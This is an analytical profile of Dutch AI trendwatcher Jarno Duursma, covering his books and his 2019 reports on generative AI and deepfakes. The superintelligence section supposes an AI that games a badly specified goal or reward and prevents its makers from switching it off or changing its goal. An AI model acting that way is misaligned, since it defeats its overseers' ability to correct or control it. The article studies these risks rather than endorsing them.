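# Jarno Duursma: Dutch technology trendwatcher, author and speaker on artificial intelligence

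## From social media to artificial intelligence: the career path

Jarno Duursma is a Dutch trendwatcher, author and keynote speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). In Dutch usage, a trendwatcher follows new developments and explains their likely effects to companies and the public, usually for a fee. In *Digital deepfake avatar*, a post on his website, Duursma says he researches technological trends, writes books and blogs about them and gives presentations. He began with social media, moved on to bitcoin and blockchain, and then made AI his main subject.

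Much of Duursma's recent work concerns generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on existing examples. Synthetic media are any such material that AI software has created or altered. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say, and Duursma uses the word for the harmful side of generative AI. In *De digitale butler* ("The Digital Butler"), Duursma (2017) offered his own definition of AI as machines performing tasks in a way that people would judge smart, because people regard such tasks as belonging to human intelligence.

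Nearly everything on record about Duursma's career comes from him or from agencies and event organisers with a reason to present him well. His early publications are the best check on the later biographies because they are dated and show what he called himself at the time.

### Social media in Groningen

In September 2013 Haystack published Duursma's first book, *Sociale media strategie in 60 minuten* ("Social media strategy in 60 minutes"), together with Frankwatching, a Dutch website on online marketing. The author's note describes him as an independent social media consultant and trainer who also writes and teaches for Frankwatching. He founded Social Media Club Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, and invented "Socialiteren", a concept that combined social media with career advice (the name plays on *solliciteren*, Dutch for applying for a job). In the book he thanks his clients "of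 the past years", so he had already been working in the field for some time.

The book is a planning manual for companies. Duursma assumes that readers know the basics and does not explain how to send a tweet or place a Facebook advertisement. Instead, he takes them through finding out what people already say about the brand online, setting goals, choosing an audience, winning support inside the company, producing material, answering customers and measuring the results. For the last step he gives the standard formula for return on investment, which is revenue minus investment, divided by investment. He adds that choosing the inputs is harder than doing the calculation, because a company must first decide how much staff time to count as a cost and whether to count money saved on recruitment agencies or advertising as revenue.

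Duursma taught social media mostly through cases. The airline KLM tried to deal with every question on social media within 24 hours. T-Mobile had to improve its online customer service quickly after the comedian Youp van 't Hek attacked it on Twitter. Burberry, by its own figures, raised sales in its physical shops by ten percent through social media. Duursma kept this method when he moved to AI. In the introduction to his 2017 book, he defends his many examples by arguing that AI easily stays abstract and that Hollywood has given people unrealistic pictures of it.

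Social Media Club Groningen evidently became SMC050, a name that combines the club's initials with Groningen's telephone code. By 2013 it had an organising team, speakers and visitors, whom Duursma thanks in his acknowledgements. By October 2017 he was calling it an "innovatieplatform" (innovation platform). The speech-technology conference SpeechTEK introduced him as the founder of a "digital trendevent" on its speaker page, *Jarno Duursma* (2019). *Trendwatcher, TEDx speaker, author and podcaster Jarno Duursma*, a later English biography, describes it as a "TechEvent" that he founded and organised "for many years". The descriptions broadened as his subject did, from social media to digital technology in general.

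He gives no year for the club's founding or his departure, but the club existed by September 2013. In his English biography, he uses the past tense when he speaks of organising the event. The biography also advertises talks on technology and the coronavirus, so it dates from 2020 or later, and he had stopped organising the event by then.

### The unfinished book, WhatsApp and blockchain

In mid-2014 Duursma started a book on digital trends, intended to cover AI, the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), the circular economy and bitcoin. In *Bitcoin Blockchain; a Gamechanger*, Duursma (2016) writes that he was well into the book when other business took up his time, and that he never finished it. He adds that such books soon become outdated. He published one part separately in February 2016 and signed it "Trendverkenner" (trend explorer).

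That publication has 55 pages, no named publisher and no ISBN. Duursma calls it a "rapport" (report). He wrote it for lay readers and warns bitcoin programmers at the start that he has simplified. He thanks three people from the Dutch bitcoin scene, Lykle de Vries, Rutger van Zuidam and Roel Boer, for explanations, examples and comments on the draft. His role was to explain what specialists knew to people without technical training, which is still most of his work.

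Duursma describes a blockchain as a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. The network gathers new transactions into a block. Computers called miners then compete to find a number that solves a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the block to the chain and receives new bitcoins as a reward. Each block refers to the one before it, so a fraudster would need more than half of the network's computing power to insert a false transaction. Duursma's main argument is that if the network can confirm a transfer of ownership, people no longer need a bank, a notary or a land registry to do so.

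He then lists possible uses. A smart contract, which is code that carries out an agreement once certain conditions hold, could execute a will. Each voter could receive one digital token to spend on a candidate. Readers could pay tiny sums for individual newspaper articles, and a dishwasher could negotiate the price of power with the electricity company. He covers the weak points late and briefly. By his figure, the blockchain could handle at most five transactions per second in February 2016, and few applications suited ordinary users. A smart contract also has trouble establishing what has happened outside the computer, such as whether a courier delivered a parcel.

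Duursma correctly predicted that bitcoin would not replace the euro within ten years. He also predicted that nearly everyone who earns a living as a trusted third party would have to deal with the Bitcoin blockchain, "accountants and notaries first". There is little sign of this so far. Dutch house buyers still go to a notary, who still files the deed with the land registry. Duursma was more sober about the currency, which was in the news, than about the underlying technology, where he relied on enthusiasts.

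In the author's note of 2017, Duursma lists a book on WhatsApp among his works, between social media strategy and blockchain, but gives no title, year or publisher. The note in the 2013 book does not mention it, so it probably appeared between the two. The subject fits what he was writing at the time. On Frankwatching, around the turn of 2016, he called 2015 the year in which businesses took up WhatsApp and expected the trend to continue. Another of his articles there, from about the same period, is titled "Social messaging: chatbots are the future" in translation.

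These articles link his first subject to his present one. A company that answers customers through a messaging app will eventually ask whether a chatbot could write the answers. Duursma had spent years advising companies on customer contact, so for him AI was the next stage of a familiar problem. When he wrote about AI at length, he chose the personal assistant as his theme and treated the chatbot as its simplest form.

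### Studio Overmorgen and Singularity University

By October 2017 Duursma owned a company called Studio Overmorgen ("Studio Day After Tomorrow"), and he now described himself as a trendwatcher and speaker. He probably started the company between early 2016 and late 2017, since its name appears in neither the 2013 book nor the 2016 report, though he may simply not have mentioned it earlier. SpeechTEK listed it as his affiliation in 2019. He leaves it out of his current standard biography and presents himself under his own name, as an independent writer and speaker. The studio seems to have been the business name for his lectures and publications, as the older descriptions give no sign of research staff or products.

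The only education Duursma mentions is a programme at Singularity University in Silicon Valley. He describes the university as a think tank and training institute for "exponential trends", meaning technologies that improve at an accelerating rate. It does not grant degrees, so "alumnus" here means only that he attended a programme.

He probably attended in May 2017. In the acknowledgements of *De digitale butler* he greets a group he calls "SUEPMay17", which looks like an abbreviation for the university's Executive Program of that month. He also thanks Neil Jacobstein, the university's AI expert, whom he quotes in the introduction on the benefits of AI. If the date is right, he attended about two years after he began studying AI, and the programme gave him contacts and material for a book already under way. Duursma names no earlier school, degree or employer in his books and biographies,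 and neither do the agencies and conferences that introduce him.

### The turn to AI

Duursma describes the change most fully in the preface to *De digitale butler*. He writes that he began actively collecting information on AI "somewhere in the beginning of 2015". He attributes this to his work, which consisted of presentations meant to help companies keep up with digital change. To prepare them, he read large numbers of books, white papers, articles and blogs, in which AI turned up more and more often. He writes that the evidence and practical examples piled up quickly and persuaded him that computer systems could take over a growing share of human skills.

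He also experimented with apps and chatbots and acquired a smart speaker with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He says the idea for his book came together on a summer weekday, when nobody had yet written a book about the rise of AI as a personal assistant, which he considered one of its most important uses. He dates the writing to early 2017, so this was probably in the summer of 2016.

His promotional pages date the start of his AI work a year earlier. On the contact page of his website, *Laat gerust van je horen!*, Duursma states that he has worked with AI daily since 2014. The speakers' agency A-Speakers goes further in its profile *Jarno Duursma*, telling clients that he "has been accurately forecasting the direction of Artificial Intelligence since 2014".

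The 2014 date has some basis. AI was one of the subjects of the book Duursma began in the middle of that year, and he said so in print in February 2016, when he had little to gain from an early date. He could have planned a chapter on AI in 2014 and started gathering material in earnest a few months later, so the two dates are compatible. But one topic among several in an abandoned manuscript is weak evidence for "daily". It also can't establish a record of accurate forecasts, because he did not publish the manuscript and nobody can compare it with what happened. A-Speakers cites no prediction from 2014, and the earliest work the agency names is the 2017 book.

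The preface is more reliable because Duursma wrote it within about three years of the events, describes specifically how he came to the subject, and gives a less flattering date than the one he uses now. Early 2015 is therefore the safest date for the start of his sustained work on AI, though he had some interest from mid-2014. This was well before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI familiar to the general public.

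### How many books

Event organisers usually introduce Duursma as the author of four books, but they do not all mean the same four. The author's note of 2017 lists the original four as books on social media strategy, WhatsApp, bitcoin and blockchain, and AI. That list fits the count of four given in 2019 by SpeechTEK and by the biography printed with *Sciencefiction wordt realiteit* (2019), a column Duursma wrote for the magazine of the agency Speakers Academy.

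The digital agency iO Digital, announcing his talk *Generative AI*, also credited him with four books, on AI, creative machines, deepfakes and blockchain. Two of these are reports he published in 2019, and the total is the same only because the list omits his books on social media and WhatsApp. The Dutch trade publication Computable wrote of "een vijftal" (five or so), which could be an estimate, and named only *De digitale butler*. SIDN, the foundation that manages the .nl internet domain, called him an "author of books on AI" in *AI software boosts our creativity* (2023). It must have counted the reports, since he had written only one book on the subject.

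| Work | Date | Publisher | Duursma's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sociale media strategie in 60 minuten* | September 2013 | Haystack, with Frankwatching | book |
| Book on WhatsApp | by October 2017 | not stated | book |
| *Bitcoin Blockchain; a Gamechanger* | February 2016 | none named | report in 2016, book later |
| *De digitale butler* | October 2017 | Haystack | book |
| Two reports on generative AI and deepfakes | 2019 | not stated | reports |

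In his current standard biography, on the page *technology trends 2030*, Duursma claims four technology books and counts the two reports of 2019 separately. Noorderlink's event announcement, *Algorithms in, Humans out?*, gives the same figures in almost the same words, but it is copied from his text and so doesn't independently confirm them. His count is consistent if the blockchain publication is included as a book. If a book must have a publisher's imprint and an ISBN, the titles of 2013 and 2017 certainly qualify, and the WhatsApp book may too.

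## The Digital Butler and his account of AI's risks

In *De digitale butler*, Duursma argues that machines are learning more and more of the tasks people associate with human intelligence. By 2017 computers recognised speech, faces and text well enough for software to start working as a personal assistant. He calls this assistant the digital butler and expected that within a few years it would be as ordinary as electricity from a socket.

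Duursma's definition of AI is loose, because it depends on what onlookers find clever. It includes Deep Blue II, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although Duursma points out that it won by calculating huge numbers of moves and could do little else. He therefore separates narrow AI, which works within one field, from general AI, which could take on any intellectual task a person can. The butlers he expected in the short term are narrow AI. To show what such systems lacked, he borrows a demonstration by Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, who showed an audience a salami pizza and asked whether it was vegetarian. People laughed, but a program would have to recognise the salami and know that salami is meat and that vegetarians don't eat meat.

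### Three kinds of assistant

The simplest butler is the chatbot, a program that holds a written conversation on a website or in a messaging app. It usually has one job, such as answering questions about a phone subscription. A virtual personal assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, also takes spoken commands, has more data about its user and can do much more, but it mostly waits for instructions. An intelligent agent can infer some of what the user wants and act on it unprompted. For example, an agent would detect a traffic jam, move the user's meeting and inform the other people, while an assistant would usually wait to be asked to move the meeting.

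The products of 2017 did not fit these categories neatly. Amy, an email program from x.ai, acted on its user's behalf by proposing times from the gaps in the user's calendar and confirming the appointment, but it did nothing else. Facebook M, the closest to a real butler, could reserve a restaurant table or choose a birthday present. Duursma rated it more accurate than its rivals because human staff handled the requests its software could not. It had about ten thousand users in April 2017.

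In his conclusion, Duursma suggests that such assistants could become a new "besturingssysteem" (operating system) after the web and smartphone apps. He means the layer through which people reach services, rather than software like Windows that runs a computer. His argument is mostly commercial. With more than four million apps in the stores, companies struggled to get theirs noticed, and maintenance cost more than they had expected. Hundreds of millions of people already used messaging apps, and people don't need a manual to hold a conversation. He also saw that Amazon would profit, since a company could pay it a few cents for each taxi ride booked through Alexa, or bid in an auction to be the first pizzeria that Alexa suggests.

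Duursma lists some twenty tasks for the future agent, including answering email, switching insurance policies, chasing unpaid invoices and ordering groceries. He expected that several specialised systems would at first share these tasks. He writes that unnamed experts thought a single agent that could combine them all was at least five to ten years away, but he was certain it would come.

Nine years later, companies now sell agents of this kind. Duursma was right about the direction, and the timing fits his forecast of "at least five to ten years", though only an early arrival could have proved that forecast wrong. The operating-system claim is still open, as agents have not replaced websites or apps as the usual way to reach a service.

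### Readers and sources

Duursma wrote the book for business professionals who want to follow new technology. He promises a practical and sober book without mathematics, and in the introduction he invites readers who like it to hire him for a lecture or a session at their company.

His reading list has about sixty titles. Six come from the research firm Gartner, four from McKinsey and three from PwC, with more from Accenture, Deloitte, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. Most of these firms sell AI or advice about it. In the acknowledgements he also thanks people at Microsoft, IBM and Google X for interviews or comments. The book is therefore a good guide to what the industry was selling and expecting in 2017, but a weaker one to how well the products worked. For example, he repeats a forecast by the computer maker Dell and the Institute for the Future that 85 percent of the jobs of 2030 did not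 yet exist, without explaining how such a figure could be calculated.

Duursma reports that LipNet, a lip-reading system from Oxford, identified 93.4 percent of words, against 52.3 percent for human lip-readers, and adds that the researchers used well-lit videos of people facing the camera and speaking in standard sentences. He is less careful with a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, one of the few academic works on his list. He writes that the surveyed researchers believe AI will outperform people at every task in about forty years, but they estimated a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years.

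### Jobs

Duursma argues that AI may hit the labour market harder than earlier machines did because it affects nearly every industry at once and develops faster. Workers who lost one routine job used to be able to move to another, but now many would have to move up to skilled work that may be scarce or beyond their reach. Highly educated people are exposed as well, because computers can take over routine thinking. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that AI can automate, now or soon, whatever a person does with less than a second of thought. Some complex jobs are long sequences of such tasks, and Ng's example is a guard watching security cameras.

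But most jobs contain many different tasks. Duursma cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that the technology of the time could automate 23 percent of a lawyer's work. The news agency Associated Press used software to write articles about company results, which let it cover smaller firms and gave its journalists more time for analysis. He also rejects the idea that the amount of work is fixed and that each automated task therefore permanently leaves less for people to do. New kinds of work appear, although nobody can predict most of them.

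Duursma doubts that mass unemployment is coming, but he thinks there could be a transition of ten or twenty years in which old jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive. People who do only routine work would suffer most. He wants companies and governments to make retraining easier, and he supports experiments with a universal basic income, though he thinks it is probably too drastic for the short term.

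This forecast is hard to test because Duursma gives neither a starting year nor a number of jobs. He notes that ageing, the retirement age and regulation also affect the number of jobs, so a rise or fall alone would not show whether he was right.

Duursma is optimistic about people at the start of their careers. Writing about ROSS, a legal research program, he says that computers could probably do the work of beginning lawyers within a few years, and that the beginners would then move on to more relevant matters. He doesn't consider that law firms might hire fewer beginners.

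### Six risks

Duursma's chapter on risks begins with opacity. A programmer can trace every step of a conventional program. A neural network learns from examples how much weight to give each feature, and even its designers may struggle to work out why it rejected a loan application or a prisoner's request for leave. One partial remedy he describes is LIME, which makes thousands of small random changes to the input to find which features affect the result.

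Duursma argues that opacity matters most when it hides the second risk, bias. The Chinese company Seedlink compared the language of job applicants with that of an employer's best staff. If most of those staff are white men between 25 and 35 with degrees, an older woman of African descent may score badly because she uses different words. The employer then hires more people like its existing staff, and their records become new training data. Managers may not notice the bias, because a computer's answer seems impartial.

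The third risk is unclear liability. Under Dutch law, Duursma writes, a driver is responsible while driving and a producer is responsible for faulty software. Neither rule clearly covers a self-driving car whose software works as designed but misjudges a situation. He leaves open who would be liable in that case, and whether people should accept some accidents from such cars if they cause far fewer than human drivers do.

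Duursma also sees a danger in giving a digital butler too much authority. After a girl ordered a doll's house through her family's Amazon Echo, a San Diego television station reported the story, and the voice commands in the broadcast made Echo speakers in viewers' homes try to order doll's houses too. A PIN code solves that problem, but it's harder to decide how far a system that detects cancer cells should also influence the choice of treatment.

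The last two risks are the loss of privacy and the power of large technology companies. Both follow from the idea of the butler, because an agent needs access to its owner's diary, messages and purchases to be useful, and these data also give the manufacturer a detailed profile. Duursma welcomed the European privacy regulation that was to apply from May 2018, but he noted that AI experts objected to one part of it. They argued that if companies may not process data on ethnic origin, they will find it harder to discover where a system discriminates. To counter corporate power, he hoped for open-source AI and called the Partnership on AI a good step, although its founders, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, were themselves large technology companies.

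### Superintelligence and the badly chosen goal

Duursma discusses superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, at the end of the chapter rather than in the numbered list. He considers it "not unlikely", since he sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and a clever system could design a cleverer one. His main source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligent machine told to make everyone smile. It might use electrodes to run a current through people's facial muscles, which would fulfil the order without making anyone happier. Bostrom wants designers to build in human values from the start, along with a preview function that lets people approve actions beforehand.

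Duursma returned to the subject in *12 risks of artificial intelligence*, a web article that he lists on his blog in Dutch and English without a date. He evidently wrote it in stages. He says Elon Musk's letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons was sent "this summer", meaning the summer of 2017. But he also mentions the 87 million Facebook profiles in the Cambridge Analytica affair, a figure that Facebook released in April 2018, and links to his 2019 deepfake report. The agency Speakers Academy lists his video on the same subject, dated May 2018. Most of the text probably dates from late 2017 and the first half of 2018.

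The first six risks are the book's, in the same order. Superintelligence, jobs and the loss of human skills, which the book covers outside its numbered list, are now risks seven, eight and twelve. Autonomous weapons and hacking, the ninth and eleventh, expand on short passages in the book's risk chapter. Only the tenth, fake content and filter bubbles, is new compared with that chapter. Duursma also develops some older points. Under privacy, he warns that cameras with the right software can measure gender, age, ethnicity and state of mind. Smart Customer Service's *AI Is Transformative, But Be Careful of Its Disadvantages* reported that he described much the same capability to a customer-service conference in Washington. The book presents the preview function as Bostrom's safeguard for superintelligence, and Duursma now asks whether ordinary AI systems should have one as standard.

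In the article, Duursma writes that superintelligence deserves serious attention but dominates the debate "a little too often". He isn't very worried about a conscious machine taking over the world. He thinks people will suffer far more often from systems that relentlessly pursue a programmed goal and ignore things people care about, such as empathy and social equality.

His example is Facebook. He argues that its algorithms have only one goal, which is to keep users on the platform as long as possible and collect their clicks and reactions. Truth is irrelevant to that goal, so falsehoods can spread as long as they hold attention. The example makes an abstract problem easy to grasp, but he offers no evidence that the algorithms had only this goal. The inventors of the smile machine wanted happiness and specified it badly, whereas Facebook earned money from the attention its algorithms captured,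 so a goal that was bad for users could still suit the company. In that case, the remedy has as much to do with the power of technology companies, his sixth risk, as with better programming.

People who put superintelligence first can accept everything Duursma writes about Facebook and still reject his order of priorities. When Facebook's algorithms do harm, people can notice it, and the company's engineers can change the code. A system much more capable than its makers might prevent them from changing it, because it could hardly reach its goal once they had switched it off or given it another. Duursma includes part of this argument in his own book when he repeats Bostrom's remark that Neanderthals and gorillas never found an off switch for humans. On this view, a wrong goal in a superintelligent system may be less likely, or further off, than one in a social network, but there might be no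 second attempt, so the work has to start early. A lack of consciousness is no reassurance either, because the smile machine doesn't need consciousness to do harm.

The two sides therefore fear the same kind of failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, lecture slides from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Avin (2018) listed badly specified goals and "reward gaming", where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, among the short-term accident risks. He classed Bostrom's superintelligence as a long-term accident risk. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study, makes a similar connection. It describes the loss of control as more worrying as systems become more capable, and points to research on making them less dependent on goals that are easy to misspecify.

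People still disagree about how to divide attention between superintelligence and nearer problems. Duursma gives no evidence that talk of the former crowds out the latter, but others later made a stronger version of his complaint. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), published in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, van Heezik (2023) reported on critics who believe that the focus on human extinction mainly helps Big Tech. This choice may matter little to researchers, since work on better goals for AI could help with both dangers. It matters more to governments, which have to choose between regulating today's platforms and restricting the development of more powerful systems. Duursma next discussed the tenth risk on his list, fake content.

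## The 2019 reports on generative AI and deepfakes

Fake content was one of twelve risks in Duursma's web article. Half of *Machines met verbeeldingskracht* ("Machines with Imagination"), his report of about a hundred pages, is about fake content, and the other half praises the technology behind it. The report refers to events of September 2019, so he finished it that month or later that year. He offers it free on his website as a successor to his 2017 book. That book covered machines that look, listen, speak and read, and the report adds imagination to those abilities.

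Duursma published the second half of the longer report separately as *Deepfake technologie*, subtitled "The Infocalypse". He calls it a textual adaptation, and most of it matches the longer report word for word, so a claim that appears in both has only one source. He wrote a new introduction that condenses the first half into two pages, and he dropped five of the nine interviews.

Both reports carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit Duursma. He describes the first report as independent and names no sponsor, but he had an interest of his own, since he ends the introduction by offering himself as a speaker on the subject. Friends and colleagues read and edited the text, but some errors remain. For example, he writes that Salvador Dalí died in 1982, but Dalí died in 1989.

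The nine interviews are the main part of the report that readers could not find in news coverage at the time. Duursma spoke to Mark Wiebes, an innovation manager at the national police, Lodewijk van Zwieten, a public prosecutor for cybercrime, and Joost Schellevis, a technology journalist at the public broadcaster NOS. Wiebes and Van Zwieten spoke in a personal capacity. He also interviewed the AI professor Marcel van Gerven, the cultural sociologist Siri Beerends, the science journalist Bennie Mols, the software specialist Berco Beute, the trendwatcher Sander Duivestein and Jelmer Frank Wijnia of the construction company Van Wijnen. Henry Ajder of the detection company DeepTrace contributed to the content, but the report has no interview with him.

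### How a GAN makes a hamburger

Duursma's main example of generative AI is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that compete with each other. A team led by the researcher Ian Goodfellow introduced the GAN in 2014. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, called it the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years.

Duursma explains the method with photos of hamburgers that don't exist. The first network, the discriminator, learns from a large set of real hamburger photos what they look like. The second, the generator, starts from random pixels and tries to make pictures that could pass for part of that set. The discriminator judges each attempt real or fake, and at first it rejects nearly all of them. The generator uses this feedback to make slightly better pictures, which are harder for the discriminator to tell from real ones. Duursma compares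 the pair to an art forger and a detective. Eventually the generator produces a picture of a hamburger that the discriminator accepts as a real photo.

He leaves out the mathematics, in which the discriminator gives each picture *x* a number *D*(*x*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *D*(*x*) for real photos and lower it for generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise *D*(*x*) for the pictures it makes. In the ideal end state, the discriminator cannot distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and *D*(*x*) is one half for every picture. The generator never receives the real photos and learns about hamburgers only through the discriminator, which helps explain why it usually produces variations rather than copies.

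### A spark of imagination

Duursma concludes from this that GANs give machines "a spark" of human imagination, which is his central claim. He argues that people also imagine things by forming new images from ones they know. He doesn't try to define imagination, but he reports how people around him described it when he asked. One said it meant working out how something will end without having to try it. A GAN that makes pictures doesn't do this, so his argument covers only some of the descriptions he collected.

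Duursma is clear that a system trained on photos of cars will never make a refrigerator, and that one trained on faces with covered ears can't add the ears by itself. Mols told him that a GAN trained on dogs may invent a dog with a new pattern of spots, but not a new animal. Beute found the music such systems made soulless, because there was no intention behind it.

Duursma also calls generative software an "idea machine", and he has better evidence for this claim. Wijnia described a program for planning neighbourhoods. The designer sets goals such as solar yield, building costs, garden size and the view from each house, and ranks them. The program produces groups of related plans and scores each plan on every goal. The designer chooses the promising ones, and the program develops those further. Wijnia said this saved time and produced options that would once have taken very long to draw,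 but that the program couldn't assess whether a plan felt right in its surroundings.

The software is useful whether or not it has any imagination. People define the space it searches and choose the measures it uses. It also seems to have little to do with GANs. Duursma admits that several of his other examples don't use them either, including OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 and the virtual celebrity Lil' Miquela, whom human animators designed. The first half of the report is therefore a general survey of generative software that opens with an explanation of one method.

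### What counts as a deepfake

Duursma reserves the word deepfake for harmful uses, but not consistently. In the longer report he calls a museum's friendly video of Dalí a deepfake clone and describes deepfakes as a splendid source of satire. The inconsistency matters for his remedies because a detector may be able to show that software made a video, but not why somebody made it. Such a detector would also flag the malaria campaign video in which David Beckham seemed to speak nine languages.

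The best-known type of deepfake is the face swap, which puts one person's face on another's body. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, as in a video of Barack Obama for which the film-maker Jordan Peele supplied the voice. In digital puppetry, an artificial head or body copies someone else's movements. In one example, a researcher who had never taken a dance lesson appeared to dance like a professional. Duursma also includes cloned voices and generated articles. He adds the cheapfake, an ordinary edit made without AI, although he says it doesn't strictly belong in the report. His example is a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. It drew millions of views, more than he reports for any AI fake.

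Duursma attributes the spread of deepfakes to a "perfect storm". They had become easier to make, social media could carry them to millions of people within hours, and there was an audience for them. People like to share news that is negative and confirms what they already believe, and attacks on the established media had made some more willing to trust obscure sources. He also worries about fakes that circulate only among extremists, because no newspaper or broadcaster would correct them there. He concedes that making a convincing video of another person still took time and effort, but points out that a poor one can also do great harm.

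Schellevis was the most sceptical of the nine. He could usually still spot a deepfake with the naked eye and didn't yet consider it a big problem. When Duursma suggested that Russia might spread a fake video of an American soldier desecrating a Koran, Schellevis called the scenario speculative. He said people who want to mislead generally choose the simplest means, such as putting an old photo in a new context, and the Pelosi video supports his point.

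### From blackmail to apathy

Some of the threats in the report had already happened by 2019, while others were hypothetical scenarios Duursma devised. The best-established cases involve women. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub became the target of a pornographic deepfake after she campaigned for a rape victim, and people shared it tens of thousands of times. In the Netherlands, the former NOS newsreader Dionne Stax was a target of the same kind of abuse. In the summer of 2019, an app called DeepNude turned photos of clothed women into nudes. Its makers took it offline after protests, but versions kept reappearing.

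Van Zwieten predicted that once an easy app of this kind existed, someone would use it against a girl at a secondary school. Schools in several countries have since had such cases. He added that the video's existence does the damage even if everyone knows it is fake. Wiebes made a similar point about extortion, saying it hardly matters to the police whether the footage is real. These remarks weaken the assumption behind much of the report that the harm comes from people being unable to tell real from fake.

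In September 2019 the technology site Gizmodo reported one well-known case of voice cloning, in which the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 because he thought a synthetic voice was his boss at the German parent company. Duursma expected much more fraud like this and compared it to the early days of phishing, when people clicked on links because they had never heard of the trick.

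Duursma's political examples are mostly hypothetical. A video of a politician making racist remarks could appear on the evening before an election, too late for a correction to help. A foreign power could stage a riot to divide its enemy, and criminals could blackmail officials or whistleblowers with sex videos. He mentions deceiving biometric checks, which identify people by their face or voice, only in the summary. His closest other example is a cloned voice that gives orders to someone's Alexa speaker.

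Duursma considers the indirect effects more serious. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a real one, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. He imagines that a genuine recording surfaces from Donald Trump's private meeting with Vladimir Putin in Helsinki in 2018. If it showed that Trump was open to blackmail, Trump could call it a deepfake. The public might also tire of trying to find out what is true and stop caring about revelations. Journalism would then lose its strongest weapon, exposure, and democracy would suffer.

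This is the "infocalypse" of the subtitle, a term Duursma credits to others and defines as an extreme devaluation of the reliability of information. The subtitle presents this outcome as much more certain than the text does, and Duursma also describes a positive scenario in which fakes make people more critical and drive them back to news organisations they trust. He has little hope that people will become more critical, since his interviewees doubted that ordinary readers would make the effort. He finds a return to trusted news organisations more plausible, and Schellevis and Mols both thought established media could gain from it.

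Van Zwieten did not fear that fake videos would lead to wrongful convictions, because investigators examine the material and a video is almost never the only evidence. Schellevis likewise expected reporters to keep looking for witnesses and checking sources, although he admitted that security camera footage of an event with no other witnesses would be harder to defend against a denial. People who come across a video while scrolling on their phones usually can't make such checks.

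### The remedies

One group of remedies starts at the moment of recording. With "controlled capture", an app such as Truepic records the time, the place and the phone's identity with each picture. Duursma writes that such apps can store these data on a blockchain and calls the result irrefutable proof of an event. That goes too far, because a blockchain can only show that a file hasn't changed since it was registered, not that the recorded scene was genuine. His 2016 report on bitcoin had already noted this kind of weakness in smart contracts. He also suggests that politicians and celebrities might log their whole lives to have an alibi, and warns that governments could demand the data or companies could sell them.

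A second defence is detection. Software can look for lip movements that don't quite match the sound, skin that is too even in colour, or missing signs of a heartbeat. It can also learn the habits of well-known politicians, such as how they raise an eyebrow, so they would be better protected than ordinary citizens. Duursma expected web browsers to eventually warn people about fake videos, but he describes detection as a game of cat and mouse and concludes that it will never be enough.

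Duursma is less careful with Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that both writes and detects fake news. He says that it recognises 92 percent of AI-written fake news, including articles by other systems, but the sentence he quotes from its makers gives that figure only for articles written by Grover itself. Beerends pointed out that criminals could distribute fake detectors, just as some supposed antivirus programs install viruses. Duursma hadn't considered this problem.

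Duursma doubts that social media companies will act firmly, because fakes that attract attention earn them money. He reports proposals to delay uploads until software has scanned them and to give reliable news sources more reach. American politicians wanted to require the platforms to build detectors. He finds this reasonable but thinks only the largest companies could afford to keep such software up to date, so the requirement would protect them from smaller rivals.

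Duursma asks whether new laws are necessary, since rules on defamation, fraud and copyright already cover much of the abuse. Van Zwieten explained that in the Netherlands at the time, cloning a voice was not a crime in itself, but using the clone to obtain money was. Duursma puts more faith in education and wants schools to add deepfakes to their media literacy lessons. In a checklist for journalists, he advises them to call the source, look for older versions of the footage and examine hands, teeth, hair and ears, which computers found hardest to imitate.

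Another option is for developers to withhold a system, which Duursma discusses only in the first half of the report. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics replied that researchers needed the full model to learn how to detect its output, while supporters welcomed the debate about what developers should publish. Duursma presents both positions without taking a side.

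### The forecasts seven years later

Duursma backed GANs, but diffusion models overtook them in the early 2020s as the usual way to generate images. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to pictures and having a network learn to remove it. The network then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, without a discriminator. The refrigerator example still holds for a system trained only on cars, but today's image generators learn from huge and varied collections of captioned pictures and can make cars, refrigerators and mixtures of the two.

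This barely weakened his other forecasts, because most of them concern what generative AI would do, not how it would work. In 2019 the best text-to-image system he could find made small pictures of birds from a one-line description. Duursma imagined bloggers illustrating their posts at the push of a button, software that completes programmers' code and drafts email, and fifty-page reports summarized in a page and a half. All of this is now ordinary. He usually marked such ideas as speculation and gave no dates, so he deserves credit for foreseeing what would happen but not when.

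He was also right that people would lose the ability to tell real from fake, at least for images. *Echt of nep?* (2026), a November article by the Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag, reported University of Amsterdam research that found people no longer see the difference. Claes de Vreese, professor of AI and society there, said the researchers had expected this to happen at some point but were surprised that it already had. The article gives no scores or number of participants and doesn't mention voices or video, so it supports his forecast but doesn't show how complete the confusion is.

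According to De Vreese, many people still believe they can spot a fake and that only others, such as the neighbour, will fall for it. Van Zwieten had described the same overconfidence to Duursma in 2019. This overconfidence undermines the checklist's advice to look closely, since someone who studies the hands and finds nothing wrong may become more confident while still being wrong. Calling the source and searching for older footage work as well as before.

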